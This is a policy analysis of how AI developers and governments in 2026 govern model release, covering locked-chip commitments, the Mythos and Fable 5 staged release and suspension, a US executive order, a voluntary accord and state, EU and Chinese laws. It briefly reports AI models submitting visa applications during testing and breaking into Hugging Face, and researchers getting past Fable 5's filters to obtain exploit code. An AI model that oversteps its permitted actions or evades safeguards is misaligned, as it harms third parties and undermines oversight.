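Investors can sue over false statements that affect the price of shares. In 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission fined two investment firms a total of $400,000 for exaggerating their use of AI, though the exaggerations had nothing to do with safety. When a company first sells shares to the public, it is liable for important misstatements in its registration document even if it did not intend to deceive. This gives a developer's lawyers a good reason to remove any safety promise the company might break. California has acted more directly by making it unlawful for large developers to ignore their own published frameworks, although they may still change them.

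### Chips that hold their owner to a rule

All of these devices depend on someone deciding to act. A proposal for AI chips would make the commitment technical. In 2025 James Petrie, Onni Aarne, Nora Ammann and David Dalrymple described "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", which would work roughly as follows:

1. The manufacturer seals each chip in an enclosure with a second, secure processor that can inspect the chip's work. If someone opens the enclosure, the chip disables itself.
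2. The owner loads a rule, for example that no training run may exceed a certain number of operations without a signed certificate from an agreed evaluator.
3. The secure processor blocks work that breaks the rule, and it can prove to outsiders which rule it is applying.
4. Changing the rule requires digital signatures from several parties, so the owner can't do it alone.

To commit for a fixed period, the owner would load a rule that expires after, say, six months and that nobody can remove sooner without the other parties' signatures. If the owner changed its mind in the second month, the chip would still enforce the rule. The secure processor would need a clock that the owner can't move forward.

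This would address both of the games described earlier. Two developers who each want to wait, but only if the other does, could check each other's chips instead of guessing. Developers who would each be tempted to cheat would be unable to. But a badly drawn rule would bind as firmly as a good one, and Anthropic and OpenAI have both found that their early thresholds needed changes. Chips can also count operations more easily than they can detect danger, so a more efficient algorithm could produce a dangerous system without exceeding the limit.

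The full system is still only a design. Nvidia's recent AI chips can already prove which software they are running, which is part of the third step. The enclosure is much harder to build, because it would have to withstand tampering by an owner with months of physical access and perhaps a state's help. Chips already in data centres lack the enclosure, so a developer could train on those instead. Nvidia has publicly opposed building remote "kill switches" into its products. An owner would accept this lock voluntarily, but the same hardware could be used as a kill switch.

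### Disclosure and waiting

| Device | What it can enforce | Use so far over AI safety promises |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators | Disclosure, subject to redactions | METR's published reviews of Anthropic |
| Employees | Disclosure, at personal risk | Warnings and letters |
| Board committee with power to halt | Waiting | No publicly known halt |
| Compulsory notice of changes | Waiting, until the notice period ends | Untested |
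| Contracts and insurance | Waiting, for one buyer or one policy | Untested |
| Liability | Payment after harm | Lawsuits over chatbots |
| Deception and securities law | Truthful statements | Suits over product safety; untested for promises to wait |
| Locked chips | Waiting, for a fixed period | Not built |

The mechanisms in use mostly enforce disclosure. OpenAI's board committee is the main exception, and much of its strength comes from commitments that two state attorneys general obtained because OpenAI needed their agreement to restructure. Anthropic and OpenAI could go further without new laws if each sent evaluators' unredacted findings to a body that can halt a release, and gave that body a veto over changes to its safety framework. Each company would then need that body's agreement before it could weaken a promise that was about to cost it money.

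## How do developers and the US government settle release order without a law?

A developer can decide who gets a model first without having promised anything. In February 2019 OpenAI published only a small version of GPT-2, a text generator, because it feared people would use the full model to mass-produce deceptive text. It released larger versions over the following months and the full model in November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. Anthropic staged the release of Claude Mythos similarly in April 2026, but its worry was more concrete because Mythos had already found serious flaws in every major operating system. By the end of June the US government was approving the first customers for a rival model.

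### Mythos goes to defenders first

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that eleven organisations would use Mythos for defensive security work. They were the technology companies Google, Microsoft, Apple and Amazon Web Services, the chipmakers Nvidia and Broadcom, the network and security firms Palo Alto Networks, CrowdStrike and Cisco, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), many partners had already been using the model for several weeks. Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use of the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

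Anthropic expected other developers, perhaps including careless ones, to reach the same level soon. It planned to give Mythos to defenders, use a weaker model to improve its filters against dangerous requests, and only then sell models of this class to everyone. It took the last step on 9 June, just nine weeks after the first announcement, when it launched Fable 5 (Axios, *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026).

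Nine weeks was too short to repair much open-source software. As of 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws in 281 open-source projects and knew of 97 repairs, or 6%, according to its own count, quoted on the Openwall security mailing list (Openwall, 2026). By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) counted 5,087 reports and 629 repairs, or 12%.

The delay comes mostly from the time people need to check each finding and write the repair. In November Anthropic had 37,966 possible flaws on its list. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 94%. Most of the rest are probably real too, but nobody had checked them. Five months after the launch, the security company VulnCheck counted only 202 findings marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger. VulnCheck counted differently from Anthropic's dashboard, so the two figures don't show a trend.

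These counts leave out flaws that the partners found in their own products, where repairs seem to have gone faster. In May Anthropic reported that the latest Palo Alto Networks release had more than five times the usual number of patches. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws, and complained that Anthropic would not release enough detail for anyone to check its figures.

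OpenAI caught up in about eleven weeks. On 26 June it began a limited preview of GPT-5.6, which a source told Axios had "Mythos-like" capability. OpenAI restricted access to that model too, so attackers did not necessarily get that capability on that date.

It is harder to say when an open model caught up. In June, Anthropic found that Kimi K2.7, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, could identify the flaws that Fable 5 had identified in one disputed report and write the same demonstration attack. But Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and much older model, could also write the demonstration, so the test shows that the task was easy and does not show that Kimi had matched Mythos.

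Anthropic has kept some of this order since the public launch. In October it created three tiers of access for security professionals, who can apply for models with fewer filters than the public versions have.

### Testing by agreement

While Anthropic and OpenAI were choosing their own partners, the government already had early access to some models through CAISI, which began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. It signed its first testing agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine describes these as voluntary agreements to evaluate models before release for national-security risks, especially in cybersecurity, biology and chemical weapons. CAISI can share its findings with a developer, but the agreements give it no power to hold a model back.

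In May 2026 some officials wanted to go much further and spoke publicly of an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves medicines. The draft order that reached the president was far milder, but it still nearly failed. The White House invited the heads of the leading companies to a signing on 21 May, then cancelled it about three hours beforehand, when some were already on their way. David Sacks, the president's former AI adviser, telephoned the president that morning and reportedly passed on an industry fear that voluntary review would turn into licensing (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026, *AI Governance by Phone Call*). Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg also lobbied against the draft, according to Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*.

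President Trump signed a nearly identical order on 2 June. The main change was to cut the government's early access from up to 90 days to up to 30. Some in the industry had wanted 14 days, according to the lobbying firm BGR.

The shorter period greatly reduces the government's workload. Frazier and Rozenshtein cite a recent stretch in which developers released six models in three months, or two a month. At that rate, if every developer used the full 90 days, officials would have about six models under review at any time. With 30 days, they would have about two, but only a third of the time to find a problem in each.

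### The order of 2 June, step by step

The order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave agencies 60 days to set up the following process:

1. The National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence, and other agencies develop classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks and similar work.
2. A developer asks the government whether a model it is building is a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides, after consulting other officials.
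3. If it is, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

The 30 days come before the release to partners, not the public release. A developer that used every step would therefore give access to the government first, then to selected organisations, then to everyone else. The order sets no limit on how long the second stage lasts.

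The order also sets no standard for models to meet. It leaves open what officials should do if they find a serious danger on day 29, and what a developer may do if officials find none. The label depends only on cyber ability, so a model that was unusually good at designing pathogens but poor at hacking would not qualify.

Because the tests are classified, a developer may not know in advance whether its model will qualify. The law firm Ropes & Gray points out that the public will have no chance to comment on the criteria, though it can usually comment on federal standards. The firm also thinks foreign developers may hesitate to give a model to a US intelligence agency.

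One clause rules out reading this part of the order as authority for a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". It limits only what officials can do under this part of the order, and another clause preserves the powers agencies already have under other laws. The Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

### Two releases in June

The government changed the release of two models that month, both before it had finished designing the voluntary process.

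The first was Fable 5, which a US government directive forced Anthropic to withdraw three days after its launch, along with Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes weeks of pre-launch testing, totaling thousands of hours, by the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private firms. The directive gave no specific details of the security concern.

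The concern turned out to come from Amazon, whose researchers had found a way around Fable 5's filters. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic replied in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that weaker models already on the market could do the same. It also reported that CAISI had tested the filters and thought them extraordinarily strong. This is Anthropic's account of CAISI's view, and the company wanted its product back on the market. But it named the models it had tested, so others could repeat its comparison with weaker models.

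Anthropic then trained a new filter that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases but also refused more harmless programming requests. On 26 June the government let Anthropic return Mythos 5 to a first group of more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Fable 5 took longer. The next day, the Pentagon and the NSA still had to agree to its return, according to Axios' *Powerful Anthropic model, Fable 5, on track to return soon* (2026).

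The Commerce Department lifted its controls on 30 June after Anthropic agreed to a set of security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*. Anthropic promised to give officials expanded early access to future models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to those models' filters. It also promised to assign staff to work with government testers and to supply computing power for their research. The company describes these commitments as partly a continuation of earlier work, but it published them on the day it got permission to sell its model again.

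The second model was GPT-5.6. Two White House offices, one for cyber policy and one for science policy, asked OpenAI to release it at first only to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wanted every relevant part of the government to test and approve the model. By then, OpenAI had been showing it to officials for about a month.

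OpenAI agreed and started on 26 June with around 20 partners, each of which the government had to approve, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI described the arrangement more mildly, writing that it had begun with a small group "at their request" and had shared the partners' participation with the government. The public got the model on 9 July, according to Automated Home, a consumer technology site. If that date is right, the request delayed general release by 13 days.

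### The unpublished framework

Officials finished the voluntary framework by the 1 August deadline, a White House official told Semafor. Three days later, they explained it to selected companies. The White House did not plan to publish the framework, and only participating companies would see the details, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The White House is not known to have published the text since.

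Outsiders know about the framework from people who were briefed or have spoken to those who were. In *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, Nolan (2026) reported that it covers closed models that have state-of-the-art abilities and present a national-security risk. A person familiar with the briefing told her that officials had not clearly defined either condition. Developers should submit a version close to the one they intend to launch, and officials from several agencies will review it.

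During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment that logs all access, and the developer's own employees face limits on using it. If officials enforce these rules, the framework restricts internal deployment, which most proposals for government oversight ignore. But a developer could use its model internally for months and submit it only when it was ready to sell. The restriction would then cover at most the last 30 days, after staff had already done much of the work that makes internal use risky.

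Companies left out of the briefings can't easily decide whether to join a scheme whose terms they haven't seen, but customers may come to prefer models that the government has reviewed. Developers of open models told Nolan that they didn't know whether they could submit a model. Some feared losing customers to closed rivals whose models had a form of official approval.

On 9 September, 28 organisations asked President Trump to publish the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) signed first, and the others included the Center for American Progress on the left and Americans for Prosperity on the right. They accepted that the government might need to keep some parts secret, but wanted it to disclose the standards, requirements and structure. Their best argument was that a government with early access can also deny or restrict the public's access, so people should know how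 it decides. Congress also needs the text if it wants to write similar rules into law.

There is a reasonable case for keeping the cyber tests secret, since developers could train models to pass them and attackers could learn what officials are worried about. The case for keeping the time limits, the right to reply or the rules for choosing partners secret is much weaker, because attackers could not use them.

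The events of June show what officials will do about a model that worries them, but they are little evidence of how the framework works, because it did not exist yet. No public account identifies a release that officials have delayed or changed under the framework. Neither the government nor the companies have to disclose reviews, so such a case could have happened without outsiders knowing.

### The September accord

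The accord of 29 September covers how companies supervise themselves. President Trump signed it with Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk, whose company xAI is now part of SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon, which both made the 2023 White House commitments, did not sign.

The companies agreed to set up strong internal controls, hire an independent outside auditor to assess whether the controls work, and create a board committee to examine the auditor's reports. Duball writes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the controls should monitor what models can do and stop the models from hacking into other systems, and that the staff in charge of the controls should have enough authority. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) reported in *Trump says top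 tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the accord leaves open the possibility of turning these steps into law "over time".

None of the steps described in these reports requires a company to delay a release. If an auditor found that a company's controls were failing, the company could still release its next model immediately without breaking the accord. The board committee could stop the release, but boards already had that power before the accord.

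A few days later President Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, to head the Super Intelligence Force, a task force overseeing the government's side (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). Its first action came after an Anthropic model under test submitted visa applications, according to a State Department spokesman cited in Gold (2026), *Trump AI directive sparks questions*. The task force told developers to report such incidents and warned that a failure to take responsibility "will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

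On 15 October the task force adopted its charter and began a 120-day work period, which should end in mid-February 2027. It commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on three subjects: cybersecurity and infrastructure, biological and other dual-use risks, and control of models (Gold's *White House's AI task force gets to work* (2026)).

The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the task force met the six companies and agreed on these:

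| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Create a safety-monitoring team from its own staff |
| 31 December 2026 | Appoint an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce how and when it will introduce technical controls on its models |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards for the controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim for a committee of independent directors to meet and check that the company is keeping to the accord |

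The list comes from the White House statement, as reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). The controls are supposed to keep models from getting into digital or technical systems in unexpected ways, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post.

Companies must hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due, so an auditor may have little to check at first. Stan also points out that the audit itself has no deadline. A company could hire an auditor on 31 December, release a powerful new model in January, receive the first report in the summer and still meet every deadline. The companies have only agreed to "aim" for the board meeting.

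#### What happens to a company that misses a deadline?

A company that breaks the accord faces no legal consequences. Semafor's report of the December meeting, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), describes the accord as nonbinding, and Duball found no announced means of enforcing it. Although President Trump called it "morally binding," it imposes no fines, and no customer or official can sue a company for hiring its auditor late.

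The company might still suffer in other ways. The dates are public, there are only six signatories, and it is easy to confirm whether a company has hired an auditor, so journalists would probably notice if one was late. The task force could also criticise the company by name. A false announcement would be riskier than a missed date, because the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which acts against misleading statements, helps lead the task force.

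### Is the scheme mandatory in practice?

People have called the June framework compulsory since before it existed. Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, described it to Nolan as a "de facto licensing regime". Ropes & Gray predicted more cautiously that a voluntary practice most of the industry follows tends to become the standard by which others judge a company. Senator Bernie Sanders, by contrast, told Lennett's publication that the order does almost nothing to protect Americans.

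If the scheme were mandatory in practice, a company that refused a request would expect the government to punish it. The best evidence is Bove's report, citing Politico, that officials asked Anthropic to take Fable 5 off the market voluntarily and Amodei resisted. Fable 5 was on sale for only three days, so this request presumably came just before the directive. OpenAI received its request less than two weeks later and complied, although it publicly objected to the arrangement on the day of the launch.

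Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI described its own case as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's. That is legally correct, and OpenAI had been working with officials before the directive, so it might have agreed anyway. But it had just watched a competitor lose its best product overnight, which is enough to put pressure on a company without an explicit threat.

Unlike a licence, taking part in a review does not protect a company from an order to stop. A company that gets a licence can go ahead, and usually has a right to reasons and an appeal if the authority takes the licence away. Anthropic had let the government test Fable 5 and had told it the release date, but still lost the model three days later. No company has publicly refused the review since August, so nobody knows what would happen to one that did.

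Officials have several kinds of pressure available, and they have not used all of them to control releases:

| Pressure | How it works | Evidence of use |
|---|---|---|
| Private request | Officials ask a developer to limit or withdraw a model | OpenAI agreed over GPT-5.6; Anthropic resisted over Fable 5 |
| Export controls | The Commerce Department bars foreign nationals from using a model without a licence | Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 |
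| Terms for lifting a restriction | The developer offers commitments and gets its model back | Anthropic's commitments of 30 June |
| Choice of customers | Officials approve who gets early access | GPT-5.6's first partners; the organisations that got Mythos 5 back |
| Exclusion from government work | The Pentagon labels a company a "supply-chain risk" | Anthropic, in a dispute over military use, not release |
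| Public criticism | The task force blames a company for an incident | A general warning to developers in October |
| Stock-market listing | Hostile officials make investors nervous | No known use; Bove thinks it gave Anthropic a reason to cooperate |

Export controls, the strongest of these, worked so well partly by accident. Anthropic shut out its American users only because it could not check nationality in real time. A developer that could do so might keep serving Americans during a similar order. It would still lose its foreign customers and foreign staff, which is probably enough to make any leading company cooperate.

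The pressure is much weaker on developers of open models, which fall outside the framework and which nobody can recall once they are released. A Chinese company that publishes its weights has no American licence to lose. So the scheme is close to mandatory for perhaps three or four American companies with closed frontier models, when senior officials are worried about a particular release. It is voluntary for everyone else, and some of those developers can't find out how to take part.

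It also depends heavily on who is in office and whom they listen to. A week before the order, Frazier and Rozenshtein warned that without a settled process, the government would improvise an excessive response to the first serious scare. The Fable 5 directive came 17 days after their warning, when the order had been signed but its process was still seven weeks from completion. The case therefore supports their warning but doesn't show whether the finished framework would do better.

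Anthropic and OpenAI both object to case-by-case decisions. When Anthropic withdrew Fable 5, it wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a "statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Several members of Congress have proposed bills that would make access or testing compulsory. According to Duball, President Trump still opposes federal legislation, and the voluntary accord is serving as a substitute.

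## What do the laws in force require before release?

The US has no federal statute that controls the release of frontier models. Three states have passed laws on these models, as have the European Union, China and South Korea. Most of these laws require a developer to have certain documents ready on the day of release but let the developer decide whether to release the model. China comes closest to requiring official consent, but its officials mainly check what a chatbot will write, not whether the model could help someone attack a power grid.

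The table shows the position on 6 December 2026.

| Law | Whom it covers | What must exist by release | Internal deployment | Can an official stop or withdraw a model? | Maximum penalty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; most duties need revenue above $500 million a year | Published safety framework and a report summarising risk assessments | Confidential summaries to the state, normally every three months | No | $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |
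| New York, RAISE Act (**not yet in force**) | As in California | As in California, plus a registration filed before development | As in California | No | $1 million, then $3 million; $1,000 a day for not registering | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 (**not yet in force**) | As in California | Registration and a report; a safety framework from 2028 | As in California | No | As in New York | 1 January 2027; framework and yearly audit from 1 January 2028 |
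| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models in the EU; extra duties for "systemic risk", presumed above 10^25 operations | Documentation; for systemic risk, also tests, safeguards and notice to the Commission | Unclear for models that never reach the market | Yes, but a developer needs no consent before release | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 2 August 2025; fines from 2 August 2026 |
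| China, generative AI measures | Generative AI services for the public in mainland China | Security assessment and filing, if the service could sway or mobilise the public | Exempt | Yes, before and after release | Suspension of the service; fines under other laws | 15 August 2023 |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | For its safety duties, systems above 10^26 operations that meet further criteria | Risk assessment and a system for handling incidents, with no deadline tied to release | Unclear | The ministry can order a company to stop or correct a violation | 30 million won (about $20,000), after a grace period of at least a year | 22 January 2026 |

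### What California requires on the day of release

California's law became the template for the other two states. *California SB 53* (2025), archived in AGORA, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A "large frontier developer" is a company that has trained or started to train such a model and that, together with its affiliates, earned more than $500 million in the previous year.

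A large developer must publish a safety framework that describes its approach to ten subjects. These include the thresholds it uses to spot dangerous abilities, the safeguards it applies, and how it reviews both before deciding to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. The law does not set the thresholds or safeguards, so a developer that chose a high threshold and promised modest safeguards would comply as fully as a cautious one, as long as it followed its framework.

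The developer must also publish a report on each new frontier model, summarizing its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. It must do this "before, or concurrently with" deployment, so it can release the report and the model together, without giving outsiders time to read the report and object. But the rule does prohibit publishing the report weeks late. Google would now risk a fine for a delay like the one over Gemini 2.5 Pro's model card, if the model was trained with more than 10^26 operations.

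Deployment here means making a model available to a third party for use, excluding access given mainly to develop or evaluate it. A test by METR or CAISI therefore does not trigger the report, but Project Glasswing probably would, because Anthropic's partners used Mythos to find flaws in their own software. So in a staged release, the report is due at the first stage, when the developer chooses its early customers, rather than when the public gets access.

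The developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its own internal use of a frontier model, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. The summaries are exempt from public records requests. A company could use a model internally for most of a quarter before the state learned of the risks, and the office has no power to order it to stop. Still, the summaries give outsiders more information than they had before, and they cover a stage that voluntary frameworks often leave out.

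Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, but the term is defined narrowly. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it leads to death or injury. A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, but from what is publicly known, the incident met none of these conditions. OpenAI might have had to report it under another category, which covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls. That category applies only if the deception happened outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and showed a materially higher catastrophic risk.

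GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes the law's approach as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while public bodies verify their claims. The statute clearly trusts companies, but it provides much less for verification, because it does not let an official test a model, inspect a company's records on demand or send in an auditor. Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank that likes the law's limited reach, worries in *California's AI law works by staying narrow* that reporting could become an administrative formality. On 18 November 2026 California's governor announced "next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight" (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). The announcement did not add any powers to the statute, so for now the state depends largely on what developers send it.

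### When a company's own policy becomes a legal duty

One strong provision of SB 53 requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework. The attorney general can sue if the developer fails to comply, so the commitments it wrote for itself become legal duties to the state.

If SB 53 had been in force when xAI released Grok Code Fast 1 despite its own honesty limit, California's attorney general could have sued, and a court would have decided whether xAI was right that the limit did not apply to coding models. The state would first have had to show that the model was trained with more than 10^26 operations, because the duty to follow a framework covers only frontier models.

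A court could also settle disputes over what a company's framework requires, such as the one over OpenAI's framework and GPT-5.3-Codex. But only the attorney general can sue for the penalty. A watchdog group such as the Midas Project can write to the attorney general, and if the state does nothing, the company's interpretation of its framework stands.

It is also somewhat unclear which document the duty covers. OpenAI has its companion document for legal duties, and Anthropic published a separate compliance framework for California in December 2025. But the statute defines a framework broadly, as documented protocols to "manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy both fit that definition, so a prosecutor could try to enforce them too. The companies would presumably reply that they had chosen another document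 for this purpose. A developer that wins this argument can make only modest promises in the enforceable document and keep its ambitious ones in a voluntary policy.

#### Rewriting the policy first

A developer can avoid the duty to follow its framework by changing the framework first. SB 53 requires a company that makes a material change to publish the new text and a justification within 30 days after the change.

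Suppose a framework forbids release of any model that scores above 50% on some test of dangerous ability, and a new model scores 60%:

1. On 1 March the developer raises the limit to 70%.
2. On 2 March it releases the model, with the required report on its risk assessments.
3. By 31 March it publishes the new framework and explains why it raised the limit.

The developer has probably complied throughout, because a rule that gives a company 30 days to publish a change seems to imply that the change is already in effect. A prosecutor could argue that an unpublished change has no effect, since the law requires the developer to publish the framework it complies with, but a court would find it hard to read the 30-day rule that way. The law also sets no standard for the justification, so "Our competitors have released similar models" would be enough.

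The law also forbids materially misleading statements about compliance. In the example, the developer could not tell customers on 2 March that the model met its published limit of 50%. Its report on the model must summarise the steps it took to fulfil the framework, and an honest summary would be hard to write without revealing the change. A careful reader might therefore notice the change on the day of release, which would embarrass the company but would not delay the release.

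SB 53 gives developers 30 days to publish changes to their security standards. If it had been in force in May 2025, Anthropic could still have narrowed its security standard just before releasing Claude Opus 4 and waited until 13 June, three weeks after the release, to publish the new text. New York and Illinois have copied the 30-day rule.

### What New York and Illinois add

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three state laws as sharing a core template, and most of their definitions match word for word. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the conservative think tank AEI, also groups them as laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The differences are small, but two of them bear on the order in which AI systems are built and released.

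New York's amended RAISE Act (New York State Assembly, 2026) forbids a large developer to "develop, deploy, or operate a frontier model" in the state unless it has a current disclosure statement on file and has paid its share of the regulator's costs. This requirement is a mandatory gate by the definition used here, and because it covers development, it applies earlier than any other provision in the three laws.

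To meet New York's filing requirement, a developer must supply its name and addresses, a list of its main owners and three people for officials to contact. New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), the codified version, requires renewal every two years, or sooner if the information changes. Nothing in the filing concerns the model's abilities or safeguards, and the Act does not let the office refuse a complete statement because a model looks dangerous. A developer that does not file faces a fine of $1,000 a day. The filing gives officials contacts they can use in an emergency, but it does not require any safeguard to be in place before a model is released.

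New York gives its new office, part of the Department of Financial Services, authority to write rules, including extra reporting and publication requirements. A developer also needs the office's agreement to submit summaries of internal risks on a schedule other than every three months, whereas a Californian developer only has to tell the state what schedule it has chosen. New York requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days. An active regulator in New York could therefore learn much more than California does, and sooner.

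The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* also requires a large developer to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the Act, examines the developer's internal controls and reports whether it has "substantially complied". The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

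The audit is due by calendar date, regardless of when models are released. A developer could release a model in January 2028, hire its first auditor that autumn and publish the findings in 2029, when it might already have replaced the model twice. The auditor also checks whether the developer followed the law and its own framework, so a developer with a weak framework could get an excellent report.

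Illinois will also require developers to register from 1 January 2027, on terms similar to New York's. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the governor signed the law on 7 July 2026 and that some duties start a year after the rest. These later duties include having a framework, so in 2027 a developer will have to register in Illinois and report its incidents there, but Illinois law will not yet require it to write or follow a safety policy. This gap matters little in practice, because any company large enough to fall under the Illinois law almost certainly falls under California's.

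### Europe can restrict a model without having approved it

Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission can request that a provider restrict a general-purpose model, withdraw it from the market or recall it, a power that all three states lack. A provider that ignores the request can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover.

For a model with systemic risk, the process runs roughly as follows:

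1. The provider notifies the Commission within two weeks of meeting the 10^25 threshold, or of learning that it will.
2. It tests the model, reduces the risks it finds, protects the weights and prepares documentation.
3. It releases the model when it chooses.
4. The AI Office, the part of the Commission in charge of these rules, can demand documents and test the model itself, including through access to its source code.
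5. If the tests raise a serious and well-supported concern, the Commission can require safeguards. Where necessary and appropriate, it can also have the model restricted or withdrawn.

Between the first step and the third, the provider does not need an answer from the Commission. Once it has sent its notice, it can release the model even if no official has read it. The Commission has the power to restrict a model, but the provider has no duty to get its consent, so the release goes ahead unless an official acts. Delay and understaffing therefore favour release, whereas the same delay would keep the model off the market if the law required consent.

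The nearest American equivalent is the export-control directive that cut off users' access to Fable 5 in June 2026, not a state law. The European power involves more procedure. The Commission can first open a structured dialogue with the provider and accept binding commitments instead of using the power, and a provider can challenge a fine in the EU's courts. Neither power is of much use once a model's weights are public.

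The Act also requires checks before sale, but these cover products for uses it lists as high-risk, such as hiring. Providers assess most of these products themselves, and the duty applies to the finished product, not the general model inside it.

#### The Code of Practice

The Act describes the duties for general-purpose models only briefly and in general terms, so the Commission had independent experts draft a Code of Practice that sets out one way to meet them. The Code was published in July 2025, and signing it is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Meta must still obey the Act and show its compliance in some other way.

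The safety chapter comes closer than anything in American law to controlling the order in which AI systems are built and released. Signatories agree to go ahead with developing, releasing or using a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. Otherwise, they must add safeguards or hold the model back. This repeats the Seoul pledge, but it is now backed by a regulator. Each company still writes its own criteria for acceptable risk and judges whether its model meets them.

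The AI Office receives an unredacted report on the model by the time it goes on sale, or in some cases up to 15 working days later if the company supplies an interim version. So the regulator, like the public in California, may first see the evidence on the day of release. When a signatory changes its framework, it must give the AI Office the updated version within five working days of confirming it, compared with 30 days in California. The office still receives the update after the change, but unlike California, it can follow up with questions, tests and eventually a restriction.

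Internal deployment is a weak point in the Act, which may not cover a model that a company builds only for its own researchers and never sells. The Act generally applies once a provider places a model on the market, and it exempts research, testing and development before then. A provider preparing a model for sale still has to consider its risks well before release, and the Code covers the model's whole life cycle. The uncertainty about internal use matters most for unreleased models like those Anthropic and OpenAI had in 2026.

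### China's filing requirement

Of these laws, only China's makes public release depend in practice on official approval. The Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, require a security assessment and a filing from any service that has "public opinion attributes" or could mobilise people. Nearly any general chatbot qualifies. The text does not plainly forbid a launch before officials accept the filing, but regulators have treated acceptance as a condition for opening a chatbot to the public.

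The rules affected when Baidu opened its chatbot, Ernie Bot, to the public. Baidu began offering it to invited users in March 2023 and opened it to everyone on 31 August, the day the company and several competitors got clearance, about two weeks after the rules took effect. By the end of 2024, 302 services had completed the filing, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China.

The tests themselves are unusually specific. A technical standard of February 2024 lists 31 risks, in five groups: content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial wrongdoing, violations of other people's rights, and unreliable answers in services that need accuracy. A national standard with a similar structure replaced it in November 2025. Under the 2024 version, a developer had to:

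- build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering all 31 risks, and give acceptable answers to at least 90% of a sample of 1,000 or more
- refuse at least 95% of the questions that it ought to refuse
- refuse no more than 5% of a separate set that it ought to answer, including questions about China's history, culture and political system
- check samples of its training data, and drop any source in which more than 5% of the material was illegal or harmful.

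The third requirement is meant to stop a company from passing by making its chatbot refuse anything sensitive. The Financial Times reported in July 2024 that officials were also testing companies' models with batches of their own questions. An employee of one company said that it had failed the first time for no clear reason and that the process took months. A developer cannot end this wait by rewriting its own policy.

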